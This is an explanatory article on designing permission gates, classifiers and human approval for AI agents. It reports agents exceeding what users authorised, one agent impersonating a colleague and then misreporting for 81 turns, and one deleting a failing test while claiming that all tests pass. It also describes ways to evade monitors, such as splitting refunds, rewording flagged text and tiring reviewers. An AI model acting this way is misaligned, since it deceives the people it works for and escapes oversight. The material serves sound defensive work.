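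Sometimes the agent has no permitted alternative to a refused call, so the refusal message should also tell it how to end the attempt. JevAct's feedback lists what is wrong and tells the agent to fix the call, ask the user for any missing details or explain why it must refuse the request. After a second refusal, the feedback tells the agent to answer the user and stop calling the tool. Repeating the same explanation seems to help little. In Sah and colleagues' 28 stuck runs, the verifier gave the same reason all three times.

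How much the specific content helps appears to depend on the agent. *Think Before You Act* tested a placebo that sent every call that would change data back to the agent once for reconsideration, whether or not anything was wrong with it. With GPT-4.1, the placebo raised the share of airline tasks solved in all three runs from 26% to 28%, while the real gate raised it to 40%. With gpt-oss-120b, both raised it from 32% to 42%, so a second chance alone was enough to produce the full gain.

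After two revisions, JevAct runs the agent's next proposal unchecked so that the gate can't hold up a conversation forever. The shop can avoid an endless loop more safely by refusing again and passing the conversation to a person.

When a check can't run, the assistant should get a different message from the one it gets when a request breaks a rule. If the order database is down, the assistant should learn that no money has gone out and that it can try again in ten minutes. Otherwise it may tell the customer that the shop has refused a valid refund.

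A refusal message can safely state the limit if the gate keeps a running total, because the assistant can't then evade the limit by splitting a $60 refund into two of $30. A judge's refusal should reveal less, because if it quotes the phrase that triggered the refusal, the assistant may try the same email again with that phrase reworded.

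## Setting thresholds for classifiers and human approvers

The judge behind the shop's privacy rule scores each email by how likely it is to give personal data to the wrong person. The gate blocks emails that score above a threshold, which the owner has to choose. Suppose the assistant writes 20,000 emails a year, 20 of them would break the rule, and the scores fall into three bands:

| Judge's score | Violating emails | Permitted emails |
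|---|---|---|
| High | 12 (60%) | 200 (1%) |
| Medium | 6 (30%) | 1,798 (9%) |
| Low | 2 (10%) | 17,982 (90%) |

If the gate blocks only the high band, it misses 8 violating emails and stops 200 permitted ones. If it also blocks the medium band, it misses only 2 but stops about 2,000. The lower threshold therefore prevents six more leaks but adds about 1,800 false blocks, or about 300 for each leak prevented. If sorting out a false block takes $2 of the owner's time, the lower threshold is worthwhile when a leak would cost her more than $600.

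### What a second judge can add

Ray proves (Theorem 2) that, for a single decision, the information available before the action determines the lowest possible false-block rate at each miss rate. No rule, ensemble of judges or wrapper around a judge can get below that rate with the same information.

The proof uses a result that Neyman and Pearson published in 1933, and the three bands show how it works. Blocking the high band catches 60% of violations and blocks 1% of permitted emails. The medium band adds 30% of violations and 9% of permitted emails, and the low band adds the remaining 10% and 90%. The gate reaches any given miss rate with the fewest false blocks by blocking from the highest band down, and it blocks a random share of the last band if necessary. For a 25% miss rate, it blocks the high band and a random half of the medium one, which gives 5.5% false blocks. Any other rule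 with that miss rate catches some of its violations in a lower band, where each catch blocks more permitted emails.

A wrapper that receives only the judge's score can therefore do no better than the table. Adding a second judge that reads the email itself can help, because it may notice something the first overlooked, but the two together still can't do better than the best possible reading of that email. More judges can't determine whose address the email contains if the text doesn't show it, but a lookup in the order records will.

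Ray used 123 pairs of tool calls to measure how much a missing fact can matter. The two calls in each pair were identical and followed the same instruction, but the instruction came from the user in one version and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge that gets just the call can only guess which version is unauthorised. When also given the source, a 7-billion-parameter model scored the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and scored both versions the same in the other 108, so the judge must also be capable enough to use the extra information.

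Sometimes a request doesn't state what the user meant to allow. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that permission checkers separated authorised from unauthorised actions better when each request stated its permitted scope. The shop's owner can do the same by defining "approved recipient" for the judge as the address on that order.

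### The price of a certified miss rate

The owner may want a guarantee that the judge misses no more than, say, 1% of violating emails. Conformal calibration, which some robot filters use to set their safety margins, can provide one. She collects n emails that are known to break the rule, has the judge score them, and picks the highest threshold at which

(number missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target miss rate.

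*CARE* (2026) states the general theorem and applies the method to errors in medical summaries. With 99 examples and a target of 1%, the gate has to catch all 99, because (0 + 1)/100 is already 1%. With 199 examples, it may miss one.

This follows from ranking the 99 examples and the next violating email by score. If the new email comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. The gate misses it only if it takes the lowest place, which happens 1% of the time.

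No threshold can certify a miss rate of 1% with fewer than 99 violating examples. With 52, the lowest rate a threshold can certify is 1/53, or about 1.9%, and the only way to meet a stricter target is to block everything. Ray had this problem when he tested 23 judges on 132 instructions, 35 of them violating. He calibrated on half of the set at a time, which left too few violations for a 5% target, so every judge had to block everything.

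Even when there are enough examples, one violation with a low score can greatly lower the threshold. With a target of missing at most 10% of violations, one of Ray's judges missed only 1% but blocked 78% of permitted instructions. False blocks become less common as the judge improves. On 60 simpler actions, a better judge met the same target with 3% false blocks.

The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of examples and future violations, so one unlucky calibration can do worse. It also applies to single actions, whose risks add up over a long run, and it assumes that future violations resemble the examples, which an attacker can change. When Ray added a 16-token note about administrator approval to the text without changing the threshold, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) tested a similar change in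 which attackers stopped leaving their exact text in tool calls. Violations under an old threshold averaged 4.8% and reached 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating on the new attacks brought them down to 0.06% or less.

At 20 violating emails a year, the shop would take five years to collect 99, even if the owner found every one. Her gate's log contains the violations it blocked, but for calibration she most needs the ones it let through. If she read 1,000 of the 18,000 or so emails that passed the lower threshold, she would have about a one in ten chance of finding at least one of the two leaks. She could write 99 examples herself in a day, but the guarantee would then cover only violations like the ones she thought of.

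### Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code

Larger companies can test a classifier on real traffic. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a classifier replaces most requests for the user's approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier doesn't check read-only tools or edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. It checks everything else, such as shell commands and web requests. A fast first stage is instructed to err towards blocking and answers yes or no in a single token. If it flags the action, a slower second stage reasons before making the final decision.

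Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 of its employees' tool calls and misses on 52 real cases where Claude went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | False blocks | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Both stages get the same input except for the final instruction. The second stage removes nearly all the false blocks, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. If these rates applied to the shop assistant's 50,000 calls a year, the first stage alone would cause about 4,250 false blocks and 3 misses, and both stages together would cause about 200 false blocks and 8 or 9 misses. The second stage would be worth adding unless one miss did the shop more harm than about 780 false blocks.

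The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from about 9 misses out of 52, with a 95% interval of 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Attempts to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions did more harm than good.

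The classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output, so the agent can't argue for its action and instructions planted in a web page don't reach the classifier. But the classifier also can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. Including the omitted text made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. This is compatible with Ray's theorem, which guarantees only that more information can't harm the best possible judge.

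Giving the classifier selected facts did help it catch attacks. In a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. When Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Miss rates from different tests are hard to compare. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 prompts that deliberately left the permitted scope unclear, and found a miss rate far above 17%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's similar reviewer for Codex denied 90.3% of overeager actions, but those cases were synthetic. The paper also warns that the reviewer does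 not guarantee security, because testers misled it into approving commands.

When either system refuses, the agent usually tries another way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode brings in the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

### How people compare

Anthropic also compared the classifier with people. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

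The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The classifier therefore missed 116 in all, of which the testers caught only 6. If a tester had checked every command after the classifier, the two together would have stopped 943 instead of 937.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits with approval fatigue, where people stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones. The size of the effect is less certain, because testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from those who saw the dangerous command early.

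The tasks were artificial and the testers had none of their own files at stake, so developers at work might read more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product that the result favours, and it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Its evidence from real use also favours auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This evidence is weaker, though, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

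People did much better in other experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who reviewed each action of a simulated assistant blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. Seven of the 18 actions in the session did so, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of prompts. People may check more carefully when they keep finding problems, although the tasks also differed in other ways. The shop owner's situation is closer to that of Anthropic's testers, since only about one in 1,000 of her assistant's emails breaks the privacy rule.

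Practice has changed quickly. In April 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 commercial agent systems asked for approval during a run, and that none relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. By version 2.1.283, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

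### When more approvals make an agent less safe

If reviewers tire, referring more actions to them can let more violations through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose chance of catching a dangerous action at the ℓ-th review is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th on.

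Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions in a day, including 5 violations spread evenly through the queue. If all 100 go to this reviewer, the chance of catching a violation averages 56%, so about 2.2 get through. If a classifier refers only the 25 it rates riskiest, and these include 4 of the 5 violations, the reviewer catches all 4 and only 1 gets through.

Turan applied the model to 125 deliberately difficult actions that a language model had scored for risk. With C = 25, the safest policy referred 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the reviewer checked everything. With C = 50, the safest policy referred 72% and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when the reviewer checked everything. These results depend on the assumed rate at which reviewers tire, which Turan did not test on people.

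In the model, an attacker could also tire the reviewer with a stream of harmless actions before submitting a malicious one. When the policy referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When it referred 26%, the chance stayed at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions.

Anthropic's 17% and 5% are consistent with Turan's assumption, but Yan's results show that shorter queues alone don't make people careful. In one of Yan's groups, a model handled 8 harmless actions and referred the other 10 to people, including all 7 that went beyond the task. They blocked 53.9% of those 7, slightly less than people who reviewed all 18 actions did. A session of 18 actions may be too short for anyone to tire.

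Yan asked another group to write rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed those decisions until they were busiest. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that reached them, and overall they blocked only about 40%. This comparison is less secure than the other one because some members of the group joined later and were not randomly assigned.

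People also respond to frequent prompts by switching them off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study with software practitioners, describes one who clicks through repeated prompts without looking closely and another who sometimes bypasses permissions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let actions through automatically.

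### What an approval screen should show

In another 31 of the reports, some of them also among the 80, the prompt gave the user too little information. Approving a request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, allows whatever code the script contains, though the request looks routine. Even a complete description of the next action may not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the violation.

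The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on violating requests, for a total of 960 decisions across all volunteers.

| Screen | Violating requests approved | Permitted requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
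| The above, plus the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last screen displayed a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The statement linked to the supporting steps in the log, but the volunteer had to decide whether the action broke the instruction.

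Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of organising it is less certain. After adjustment, the last screen had 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the one before it, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 more. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, the two screens did equally badly, with 7 of 30 approved on each. The last screen also relies on software that tracks where each file came from, and a confidently worded but wrong summary could mislead a reviewer.

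The volunteers were unpaid and saw far more violations than a real approver would, yet they still approved nearly a quarter of them on the best screen. Better screens also take longer. Reviewing 200 calls a day would take the shop's owner 54 minutes with the short description and 111 minutes with the combined effect, so she has time for the better screen only if she reviews fewer calls.

### Dividing the work

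*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement: rules that always deny come first, then rules that always allow, and a person decides whatever is left. It sorts actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone can undo them. With a classifier added, the owner can sort the assistant's calls in four steps:

1. If stored facts settle the question, use a rule. This covers the price of an order, the daily cap and the revocation flag. A person adds nothing to a correct subtraction.
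2. If the action is easy to undo, let it run and review the result later. In an example from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 agent actions stayed inside a sandbox and needed no review. Of the other 720, the reviewer refused 7, and only 3 reached a person. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds all of an agent's changes until the user accepts them together at the end. Neither method works for a sent email or a leaked password.
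3. If the action needs judgement and can't be undone, send it to a classifier and choose a threshold from the costs of misses and false blocks.
4. Refer an action to a person if the classifier is unsure, or if a single miss would cost more than the shop can bear.

For the emails in the three bands, the costs of allowing, blocking and referring can be worked out directly. Take $600 for a leak and $2 for a false block, and value the owner's time at $30 an hour. Suppose she performs as well as the volunteers did on the best screen, catching 76% of violations and wrongly refusing 14% of permitted emails. The yearly costs are then roughly:

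| Judge's score | Allow all | Block all | Refer all to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $7,200 | $400 | $1,900 |
| Medium | $3,600 | $3,600 | $1,900 |
| Low | $1,200 | $36,000 | $10,400 |

The gate should block the high band, refer the medium band to the owner and allow the low band. The owner then has about seven emails a day to review, which takes four minutes, unless an outage floods the queue.

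But only about one medium-band email in 300 breaks the rule, so she will spend most weeks approving harmless ones and may stop reading them. If she caught only 5% of violations, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, referring the medium band to her would cost at least $3,900, which is more than allowing it all would cost. With the same rate of wrong refusals, she would have to catch at least 28% of violations for referring the band to cost less than allowing it.

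She can measure this by using the vendor's method on herself. Someone else occasionally adds a violating email to her queue, set up so that the system will never send it, and records whether she refuses it. If she catches 15 of the first 20, the reviews are worth keeping. If she catches 2, she should change the screen or stop referring these emails, because approving them unread adds delay but no protection.

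## Adding up risk over a long run

A gate's miss rate describes single calls, but the owner has to live with the total. Suppose each of the assistant's calls has the same chance p of breaking a limit, and no call affects another. The assistant then gets through one call safely with probability 1 − p, through two with probability (1 − p)², and through n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one violation in n calls is therefore

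1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The assistant proposes one violating call per 1,000. In Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, the classifier stopped 89% of them and the human testers stopped 13.6%. A gate that catches 89% misses 11%, so p, the chance that a call is a violation and gets past the gate, is 0.001 × 0.11 = 0.00011. For a gate that catches 13.6%, p is 0.000864. The table gives the chance of at least one violation over three periods.

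| | One day (200 calls) | 20 working days | One year (50,000 calls) | Expected violations a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 18% | 98% | Over 99.9% | 50 |
| Catches 13.6% | 16% | 97% | Over 99.9% | 43 |
| Catches 89% | 2.2% | 36% | 99.6% | 5.5 |

The weaker gate hardly changes anything. The better one reduces violations from one every five working days to about one every 45, but the shop will still almost certainly have a violation within the year.

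### A risk budget for each call

The owner can also start from the total risk she accepts and work out the risk allowed per call. If she accepts a 1% risk in a run of 200 calls, each call can carry a risk of at most 1 − 0.99^(1/200), which is about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. Since one proposal in 1,000 is a violation, the gate can miss at most 5% of violations.

A 1% daily risk of a violation adds up to a 92% risk over 250 working days. Keeping the risk for the whole year within 1% allows only one violation in 5 million calls, so the gate may miss only one violating proposal in 5,000. Conformal calibration requires 19 violating examples to certify a 5% miss rate, but nearly 5,000 to certify a miss rate of one in 5,000. At 50 violating proposals a year, collecting that many would take about a century.

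The same gain in per-step accuracy adds more error-free steps when the error rate is already low. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to calculate how many steps a model can complete before its chance of a perfect run falls to one half. The result is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%.

### If calls affect each other

The formula assumes that calls are independent and equally risky. Suppose instead that the 5.5 violations a year come in batches of five, because a customer has found a wording that gets past the judge. The chance of a violation on any given day then falls from 2.2% to about 0.4%, but when violations do occur, there are five in one day.

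The risk budget still holds however the violations cluster, because the chance of at least one can't exceed the sum of the individual calls' chances. An average chance of 0.005% per call therefore keeps the risk for a 200-call run within 1%. But that has to be the average over the whole run, and a short test measures only early calls, before much has gone wrong.

When risk changes during a run, the hazard hₖ replaces p. It is the chance that the k-th consequential call breaks a limit, given that none has been broken so far. The chance of staying safe is then (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ). This holds even if the calls are not independent. An ordinary mistake, such as confusing two customers called Lee, can raise the hazard of later calls without breaking a limit itself.

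### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, a 2010 paper by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, shows how much errors can add up when an agent learns by copying an expert. Suppose the agent errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert gets into, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the agent's total cost can exceed the expert's by up to εT². For example, a car that has learned from a good driver has rarely seen the edge of the road, so if it drifts there once, it may steer wrongly at every remaining step.

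With ε = 0.001 and T = 200, isolated errors would add 0.2 to the cost on average, while the worst-case bound allows 40. Doubling T doubles the first figure and quadruples the second. If the agent soon gets back on course after an error, its cost grows roughly in proportion to T.

Sinha and colleagues measured a related effect in language models, using a task that needs no planning. The model has a list of five-letter words, each with a number. At each turn it receives one word and adds that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

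The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers to separate the effect of mistakes from the effect of length. When all the earlier answers were correct, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The models became less accurate as the researchers planted more wrong answers, and larger size did not prevent this. A likely reason is that models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of errors probably continues with another error.

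Qwen3 models that reason before answering kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Many current agents run on models that reason first, so the effect of earlier errors on later accuracy probably matters less than it did in 2025. But while a model can recompute a wrong sum, reasoning can't reverse an action it has already taken, such as refunding the wrong customer.

Newer evidence from realistic tasks suggests that an uncorrected first mistake is the bigger problem. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified 6,967 mistakes in failed software and computer-use runs. Faulty actions made up 45% of the mistakes, but only 35% of those actions were root faults. Invalid commands and repeated actions usually followed from a mistake several steps earlier.

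*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner" and sent its question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

They also used a language model, without a human check, to trace the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the runs where they could measure it, the first error typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of all 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, and no response fully removed the error. Because every run in the sample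 failed, the study can't show how often agents catch their mistakes in runs that succeed.

### Errors between agents

Dividing the work among several agents could help if they check each other, or hurt if they pass errors on. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the first agent's instructions and counted how many other agents adopted it. In systems arranged as a chain, the error spread from one agent to the next. The paper's model of this spread has the same form as the formula for accumulated risk. If an agent receives the error from three others, and each has a 30% chance of causing it to adopt the error, the chance that it does so is 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

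In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They report that errors were amplified 17.2 times when agents worked separately and 4.4 times when a coordinator checked their work. These figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, not how many more tasks fail, so they don't justify multiplying the shop's risk by 17.

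The share of failed tasks rose much less, from 53.4% with a single agent to 63.0% with separate agents, a factor of 1.18. With a coordinator, it was 53.7%, practically the same as with one agent. The separate agents never exchanged messages, so they couldn't have passed mistakes to each other. A program joined their answers together, mistakes included. Kim and colleagues found that their amplification measure had no significant effect on success once they accounted for other differences between the teams.

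The type of task mattered more. A coordinated team did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. Separate agents did 70% worse on a planning task in which each step depends on the last. A coordinator seemed to reduce how often agents left out a fact established earlier, an error that matters for limits. The rate was 8.3% with a coordinator and 24.1% with separate agents.

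### Limits that the agent overlooks

An agent can also break a limit without having made any earlier mistake. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied limits that a user states early and the agent later overlooks, with no attacker involved. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to delete a file of experimental data, but to back it up first. A long, harmless conversation about Kyoto and architecture follows. Then the user asks the agent to resume the earlier task and delete the file, without mentioning the backup.

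They built 103 scenarios of this kind, covering email, finance, files, calendars and devices, network requests and scripts. Each scenario has four versions, which combine a short or long history with the limit either restated or not when the task resumes. The long histories add 56 to 160 messages, or about 6,000 tokens. They ran every version five times on each of seven models.

The table gives the share of runs in which the agent finished the task but broke the limit. The last column counts pairs of long runs in which the agent obeyed the limit when the user restated it and broke it when the user didn't.

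| | Short, restated | Short, not restated | Long, restated | Long, not restated | Overlooked limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% | 11.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0% | 0% | 2.9% | 9.7% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% | 27.8% |

Of the seven models, Kimi-K2.6 overlooked limits least often and Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, did so most often. GPT-5.5 almost never skipped the backup when the same request came after a short history. This counts against the objection that the second request replaced the first and the agent was therefore right to skip the backup. The failure required both a long history and a limit that the user didn't repeat.

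The agent still had the whole conversation in its context, so compaction can't explain the result. In Chen's tests, by contrast, no model broke a rule that was still in its full history. The two studies used different tasks, and in Shen and colleagues' scenarios the latest message repeats the dangerous half of the original instruction but omits the safe half, which may make the limit easier to miss.

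### When a violation becomes certain

Shen and colleagues also prove a theorem about agents that keep running. Suppose that, as long as the agent has stayed safe, its hazard at the k-th opportunity to break a limit is at least εₖ. The chance that it is still safe after n opportunities is then at most

(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − εₙ) ≤ exp(−(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ)),

because 1 − x is never larger than e⁻ˣ. If the sum of the εₖ grows without limit, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, and a violation is certain to happen eventually. The proof doesn't assume that the opportunities are independent.

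A constant hazard, however small, meets this condition, and so does one that falls slowly, such as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. With that falling hazard, the chance of still being safe after n opportunities is 1/(n + 1), or 1% after 99. If the hazard instead halves each time (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), its sum never exceeds 1, and the agent has a 29% chance of staying safe forever, even though the hazard never reaches zero.

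The theorem doesn't establish that any real agent has such a minimum hazard, and the experiments can't either, since each conversation resumes only one task. Reducing the hazard by a fixed factor only delays the first violation. To keep a violation from eventually becoming certain, a designer needs a safeguard that brings the hazard to zero or makes it fall fast enough.

### A remedy with two layers

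The first part of STAR-Guard, Shen and colleagues' remedy, is meant to keep the limit in the agent's context. As each user message arrives, a language model checks it for a lasting limit. If there is one, STAR-Guard stores the limit outside the conversation, along with what it applies to, what triggers it and a check that a program can run. When a later message starts or resumes a task, a model picks out the stored limits that apply and adds them to the request.

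The second layer is a fixed program that checks every tool call against those limits. If the agent tries to delete the file without a backup, the program makes the backup, confirms that it worked, and checks the deletion again before allowing it. If the user has forbidden the deletion altogether, the program blocks it.

With both layers, GPT-5.5 broke no limits in the long runs where the limit wasn't restated, and it completed 94.0% of the tasks safely, up from 76.3%. Qwen3.5-4B's violations fell from 31.1% to 1.9%. For that model, restoring the limits alone brought violations down to 4.3%, and the fixed check alone brought them down to 2.1%. Some violations remained with the fixed check partly because it can check only the limits that a language model has found and stored correctly.

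### What zero violations can establish

GPT-5.5 committed no violations in 515 runs. If the runs were independent, the upper limit on its true violation rate would be 0.6%, because a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing no violations. But the runs repeat 103 scenarios five times each, and a model that handles a scenario correctly once will probably do so again. Counting each scenario once raises the limit to 2.9%.

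The second figure is the fairer one. After allowing for the repetition, Shen and colleagues put the 95% interval for GPT-5.5's original rate of overlooked limits at 6.4% to 17.1%. With 515 independent pairs of runs, the interval would have been about 9% to 14%. We would expect the wider interval from roughly 140 independent pairs.

At a rate of 2.9%, an agent would have about an even chance of committing at least one violation over 25 resumed tasks. The result is good evidence that the remedy removes most of the problem in these scenarios, but it can't show that an agent will be safe for a year.

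It also covers a narrow set of limits. In every scenario, the agent has to do one specific thing before another, such as making a backup before deleting a file, and a program can check that exactly. The result is therefore weak evidence about the shop's privacy rule, which depends on what an email means, or about attackers, who were absent from the tests.

### Limits that weaken as work changes hands

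When several agents share a task, a limit has to hold through every handover. In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call the weakening of limits as a task proceeds "constraint drift". A limit can lose its detail in a summary, so that "do not delete outside auth" becomes "clean up irrelevant files". Permission to read can become permission to edit when one agent delegates to another. Private data can leak through a message between agents, and a log can record an action without evidence that anyone authorised it. An agent can also break a limit to succeed at its task, for instance by deleting a failing test and reporting that all tests pass.

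One proposal is for the system to keep limits as signed records, each with a version number and an expiry date. An agent proposing an important action would have to refer to the current version. If the owner revoked an assistant's permission to send emails while the assistant was handing a case to a second agent, the second agent couldn't send one based on the old instructions.

Part of this idea was tested by replaying 4,979 recorded runs of multi-agent systems. Without any defence, private data leaked into 27.2% of final answers, and it leaked through internal messages or shared memory in 68.8% of runs. Filtering the final answers cut leaks there to 2.9% but didn't change the rate of internal leaks. Checking the internal channels as well cut internal leaks to 4.6%.

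The replay shows that a check on the final output can miss most of what happens inside the system. It doesn't show how agents would behave with the extra checks, because the recorded agents couldn't react to a message with its private data removed. They might have failed the task or found another way to get the data. The internal figure also overstates the harm, since an address passed between two of the shop's own agents has not yet reached a stranger.

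### Lowering the total

Storing limits outside the conversation protects them from compaction and a long history, but the stored records can go out of date. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that a stored credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse. Each stored limit or permission therefore needs a source, a scope and a way to revoke it.

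Restating the limit is the easiest measure. For GPT-5.5, it cut violations after a long history from 12.4% to 1.0% with no other safeguard. The harness can do this automatically whenever a task starts or resumes, but it should insert the specific limit, because a general reminder to follow all earlier requirements lowered Qwen3.5-4B's violations only from 31.1% to 28.0%. Asking a model to recheck its own work is unreliable. In Sinha and colleagues' adding task, rechecking helped some models at first but filled their context windows sooner, and it barely helped models that reason before answering.

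Checkpoints, where the harness saves the agent's state so that it can restore it later, are of limited help in recovering from failures. Wang and colleagues judged that going back would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in something like the plan or the original instructions, so the agent would have repeated it. Going back also doesn't reverse a payment, and a restored agent may send it again. Checkpoints are more useful when a program or a separate judge uses them to check what the agent is treating as true against the records. For the shop, that means looking up which Lee received the refund before the assistant writes to either of them.

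Shorter runs help only if the hazard rises during a run. With a constant hazard, ten runs of 20 calls carry the same total risk as one run of 200. If the hazard instead starts at one in a million and rises by one in a million with each call, a run of 200 calls has a 2.0% chance of a violation, while ten runs of 20 have a combined chance of 0.2%. The shop could start a new run for each customer, provided that each run reads the order records and not the previous run's summary, which could carry over the old mistake.

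Fixed checks can remove part of the risk completely. Of the assistant's 50 violating proposals a year, 20 are emails that need a judge. Suppose the judge catches 89% of these, and code can check the other 30 proposals against correct records. Suppose also that restating the privacy rule cuts the number of violating emails to a tenth. Restating a limit had roughly that effect on GPT-5.5, though the effect may differ for the shop's rule.

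| | Violations a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that catches 89% of everything | 5.5 | 99.6% |
| Fixed checks for the 30, judge for the emails | 2.2 | 89% |
| The same, with the privacy rule restated | 0.22 | 20% |

Even in the last row, a leak occurs every four or five years on average, so the owner also has to limit how much damage a single violation can do.

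## Capping the loss when an error gets through

Suppose a wrong refund has passed the gate and whatever caused it is still there, so the assistant keeps sending more. The most the shop can lose before someone stops it is

largest action × actions per minute × minutes until someone stops it.

A payment tool might reject refunds above $500 and allow at most four a minute. If the owner takes 30 minutes to notice a problem and switch the assistant off, the most it can lose is $500 × 4 × 30 = $60,000. A total budget also caps the loss, and the lower cap applies. With a budget of $5,000 a day, the eleventh $500 refund fails, two and a half minutes after the first.

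The budget matters most when nobody is watching. If the refunds start at night and the owner wakes ten hours later, the first bound grows to $1.2 million. The second is still $5,000, or $10,000 if the run crosses midnight and the budget refills. The budget helps less against slow errors. An error that wastes $400 a day never reaches the budget but costs $100,000 over a year of 250 working days, so someone still has to compare refunds with orders from time to time.

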